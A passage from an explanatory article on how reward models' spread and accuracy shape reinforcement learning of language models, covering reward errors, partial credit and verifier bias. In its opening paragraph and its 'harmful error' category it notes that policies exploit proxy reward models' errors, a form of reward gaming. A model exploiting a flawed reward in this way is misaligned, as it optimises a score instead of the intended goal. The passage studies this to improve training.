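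The perfectly accurate model with low spread raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs (about one pass through the prompts), training on a proxy raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. This advantage disappeared with longer training, because the policy exploited the proxies' errors and the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. Training on accurate rewards also generally changed the policy less for a given improvement.

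After the first epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward model's spread and −0.28 with its accuracy on Pythia's outputs. An average of spread and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. But these figures come from six reward models, one of which the researchers had built to have low spread. In three variations of the experiment with a smaller Pythia model, the correlation for spread was only 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39. In the second, the five trained reward models had similar spreads, so spread could explain little of the difference in gains.

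Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B, which had first learned to imitate good answers.

| Reward model | Spread | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Gain in its own score | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.500 | 71.6% | 0.49 | 0.280 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.562 | 73.7% | 0.48 | 0.278 |
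| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.600 | 73.7% | 0.74 | 0.320 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.644 | 67.6% | 0.90 | 0.274 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the most spread, and the policy learned to raise its score the most, but little of that gain carried over to the true reward. The best reward model also depended on the policy. For a smaller Pythia model, GRM-Gemma-2-2B did at least as well as any other, despite having the lowest spread. For an instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B did best. A reward model can separate one policy's likely outputs well and another's poorly, so no single ranking of reward models holds for every policy.

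Spread also matters when the model stays fixed. *p1* (2026) studies the search for a better system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each question. The researchers isolated the spread between system prompts by subtracting the variance among responses from the total variance. When they ran the search separately on ten competition mathematics problems, the gain in reward rose roughly in line with this spread. Searching on a single problem with enough spread brought an improvement, while searching on a larger set of problems at once brought none.

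### Errors that speed up learning

A wide spread of rewards at the start of training doesn't guarantee fast learning either. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy can get stuck on a likely but mediocre output even when every reward is correct.

One of their simulations has five outputs. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1 each. The table shows how fast each logit changes at the start, first with the true rewards and then with a false reward of −1 for the mediocre output.

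| Output | Starting probability | Change with true rewards | Change with the false reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad output | 15% | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With true rewards, the mediocre output's logit rises eight times as fast as the best one's, because the policy produces it ten times as often. The mediocre output's probability climbs towards 100%, while the best output's falls from 5% to roughly 0.02% before it starts to recover. By then, nearly every sample is the mediocre output, so the spread in rewards has almost vanished. With the false reward, the policy moves directly to the best output and produces it with 90% probability after about 15 units of training time. Reaching that probability with the true rewards takes over a thousand times as long.

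The false reward speeds up learning even though it starts with less spread, 0.19 compared with 0.82. Starting spread doesn't fully predict learning speed because training can eliminate that spread.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. If the best output starts with a small enough probability q, the time to reach it grows at least as fast as q^(−14/13) with the true rewards and at most as fast as 1/q with the false one. The ratio of these bounds grows very slowly as q shrinks, so the theorem alone guarantees a much smaller relative speed-up than the one in the simulation.

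This analysis leads them to sort reward errors by their effect on learning:

- An error is *harmful* if it scores a bad output above the best one, which invites the policy to exploit it. Giving a likely bad output a middling score can also do harm, because the policy may get stuck there.
- An error is usually *benign* if the output is very unlikely, or if its false score is below the policy's average and it is not one of the best outputs.
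- An error is *beneficial* if it gives a low score to a mediocre output that the policy would otherwise settle on.

These proofs use exact gradients, a single prompt and a simplified policy. The main theorem also assumes that making one output more likely does not directly affect the logits of the others, but outputs in a real language model share features. If the mediocre output resembles the best one, rewarding it can help the policy find the best one. If their features point in opposite directions, the delay is longer, and the policy may never reach the best output.

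### Rating reward models by the harm their errors do

Shang and colleagues used this classification to adjust the usual accuracy measure. Their *harm-aware accuracy* does not penalize a wrong ranking if the worse output still scores below the average of the policy's own outputs, because training is then unlikely to make that output more common.

The researchers trained four language models with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy, but its rank correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to likely outputs did not consistently help. When they measured accuracy on a standard benchmark instead of the training prompts, the predictions were much worse.

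The next table shows how much of the largest gain available from the 13 reward models a developer would lose by choosing the most accurate one.

| Language model | Choosing by ordinary accuracy | Choosing by harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 3% | 3% |

The new measure identifies the best reward model for both Llama models but does slightly worse than ordinary accuracy for OLMo. Results are hard to predict because the same reward model can help one language model and harm another. One that ranked 83% of pairs correctly gave OLMo the largest gain of all 13 reward models but made Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct far worse than before training.

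### When partial credit hurts

Rewarding partly correct answers can leave a model stuck giving mediocre ones. Suppose an answer has to satisfy two constraints, and a model satisfies the easy one 60% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time, independently. If each constraint earns half a point, the reward has a variance of 0.065, but 92% of it comes from the easy constraint. If only fully correct answers earn a point, the variance falls to 0.012, but all of it comes from whether answers satisfy both constraints.

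Shang and colleagues compared these two rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start of training, partial credit could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well. Llama and OLMo models showed similar patterns.

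With the all-or-nothing reward, however, the model learned both constraints in only about half of the runs in the main experiment and neither in the rest. The model has to produce some fully correct answers by chance before it can learn from them. In the example where 60% of answers satisfy one constraint and 2% satisfy the other, only 1.2% satisfy both. Even with 96 answers per prompt, the number Shang and colleagues sampled for Qwen, 31% of groups would contain no fully correct answer.

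Starting probabilities don't determine which reward works better either. In some other pairs of constraints, one was much harder than the other at first, yet the model learned both quickly with partial credit and sometimes failed to with the all-or-nothing reward. Shang and colleagues cite research in which models that almost never succeeded at first did better when training began with partial credit and later switched to rewarding only full success.

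### Groups in which every reward is the same

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with identical rewards, and such groups can arise by chance even when the policy's answers differ in quality. With a right-or-wrong reward and groups of eight, a policy with 95% accuracy gets every answer right in 66% of groups, and one with 1% accuracy gets every answer wrong in 92%.

In one run reported in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics in a single language, with a verifier that required an exact match to the reference answer. In all five logged training steps, the rewards within each group were identical, so the gradient was zero.

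Such a verifier can remove the spread in rewards by rejecting right answers along with wrong ones. In a separate test of Qwen3-8B, the verifier rejected 64% of the right answers to Japanese questions. In 307 of 308 cases, the model had put the number in angle brackets. If a model always formats its answers that way, an exact-match verifier gives zero to both good and bad reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues then mixed languages and difficulty levels within each group. With Qwen3-8B, rewards varied in five of ten steps, and the gradient was no longer zero. But the model also changed in this comparison, and a nonzero gradient may not be useful. If every answer to an easy question earns 1 and every answer to a hard one earns 0, mixing the questions makes the rewards vary without showing which answer to either question is better. These updates average zero, so they add only noise. Accepting equivalent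 ways of writing a number would address the cause more directly.

*ReDit* (2025) proposes adding zero-mean random noise to right-or-wrong rewards. It cites the theorem of Razin and colleagues as a reason to expect faster learning, and reports better performance and faster convergence. But the theorem concerns the spread of expected rewards across outputs, which such noise leaves unchanged. When all the rewards in a group are identical, the noise would produce random updates. These may help the policy explore, but they carry no information about which answers are better.
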